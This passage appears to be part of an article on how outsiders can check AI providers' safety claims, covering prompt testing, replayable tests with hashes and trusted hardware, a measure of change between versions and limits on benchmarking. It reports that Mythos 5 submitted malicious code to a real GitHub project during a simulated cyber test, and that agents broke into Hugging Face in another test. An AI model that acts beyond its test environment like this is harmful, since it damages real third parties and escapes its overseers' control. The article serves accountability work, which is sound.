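The prompt seems to have helped Fable 5 a great deal with conversations about suicide, while the older Sonnet 4.6 did worse on child safety with a prompt than without one. Nobody could have worked out these results by reading the prompts. The margins of error are as large as 14 percentage points, and each model may have had its own version of the prompt.

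Published descriptions of filters have the same weakness. Anthropic lists cyber activities that Fable 5's filters should block or allow, and says the examples describe the classifiers' "current intended behavior". An auditor can use the list to decide what to test, but not as evidence that the filters work.

Neumann and colleagues still see some value in prompts, because dated versions can show who changed an instruction, when and why, and may expose a gap between what a company promises and what it does. But they want regulators to judge a system mainly by testing its outputs in different languages and settings, and to repeat the tests whenever the prompt changes.

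### Tests that the public can replay

Test results are more convincing if outsiders can repeat the tests. A provider could make that possible in four steps:

1. It includes a hash of each version of the service in that version's name.
2. It runs its safety tests in a TEE, which signs the complete transcripts and the hashes of the questions.
3. It leaves a copy of the tested system with an independent archive, and announces in advance when the archive will release it. This might be when public models have caught up in every dangerous ability.
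4. After the release, anyone can compare the copy with the hash, ask the same questions and see whether the answers match the transcripts.

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the provider would have to make the system always give the same answer to the same question. The provider could also run the tests five times and publish only the best result, unless the TEE adds every run to a public log. While the system is still secret, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model produced some of the recorded answers.

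Replaying the tests on live versions could reveal changes much sooner. *RADE* (2026) defines a simple measure of how much a service has changed:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)].

This is the share of requests *x* for which version *t* and the next version choose different outcomes, such as answering and refusing. If 60 out of 2,000 requests have a different outcome after an update, *D* is 3%. Someone has to read those 60 requests to judge the change, which could be good if the filter now lets 60 harmless questions through, or bad if some of them are harmful. *D* stays at zero if the service still answers but less well, so it would have missed the invisible safeguard that Anthropic first built into Fable 5.

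*RADE* recommends testing each update on new requests as well as the fixed set, which also helps if a provider has trained its filter on the public questions. Outsiders may need permission for this testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers they examined had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage outside evaluation. They propose legal protection for benchmarking in the public interest.

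In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test on a simulated network, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic later investigated by restarting the test many times from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. An outsider with the transcript and access to the same models could check those figures.

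### "The service is safe"

A provider can make a narrow claim that someone could disprove, such as "in March, this filter blocked 1,964 of 2,000 new requests for weapons help". To prove its whole service safe, it would need good evidence about every filter, the model, the prompts, the monitoring of past traffic and the employees who can change them. It would also have to show that no harmful use had escaped its tests, which nobody can do for a general-purpose model, even with every component published.

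Even a well-supported claim about a public service does not cover how the company uses the same model internally. When Mythos 5 attacked the GitHub project, Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that it uses on its general-release models. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had also switched off such safeguards for the July test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Turning off filters can be reasonable when researchers want to measure what a model can do. But Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that developers' published evaluations may not have represented how they used their models.

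Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, as less likely when customers use its models than when the company uses them itself. Even if a provider attached a valid attestation to every public answer, those attestations would give no evidence about its internal use. To cover internal use, the provider would also have to commit to its internal safeguards and let an auditor see who can switch them off.
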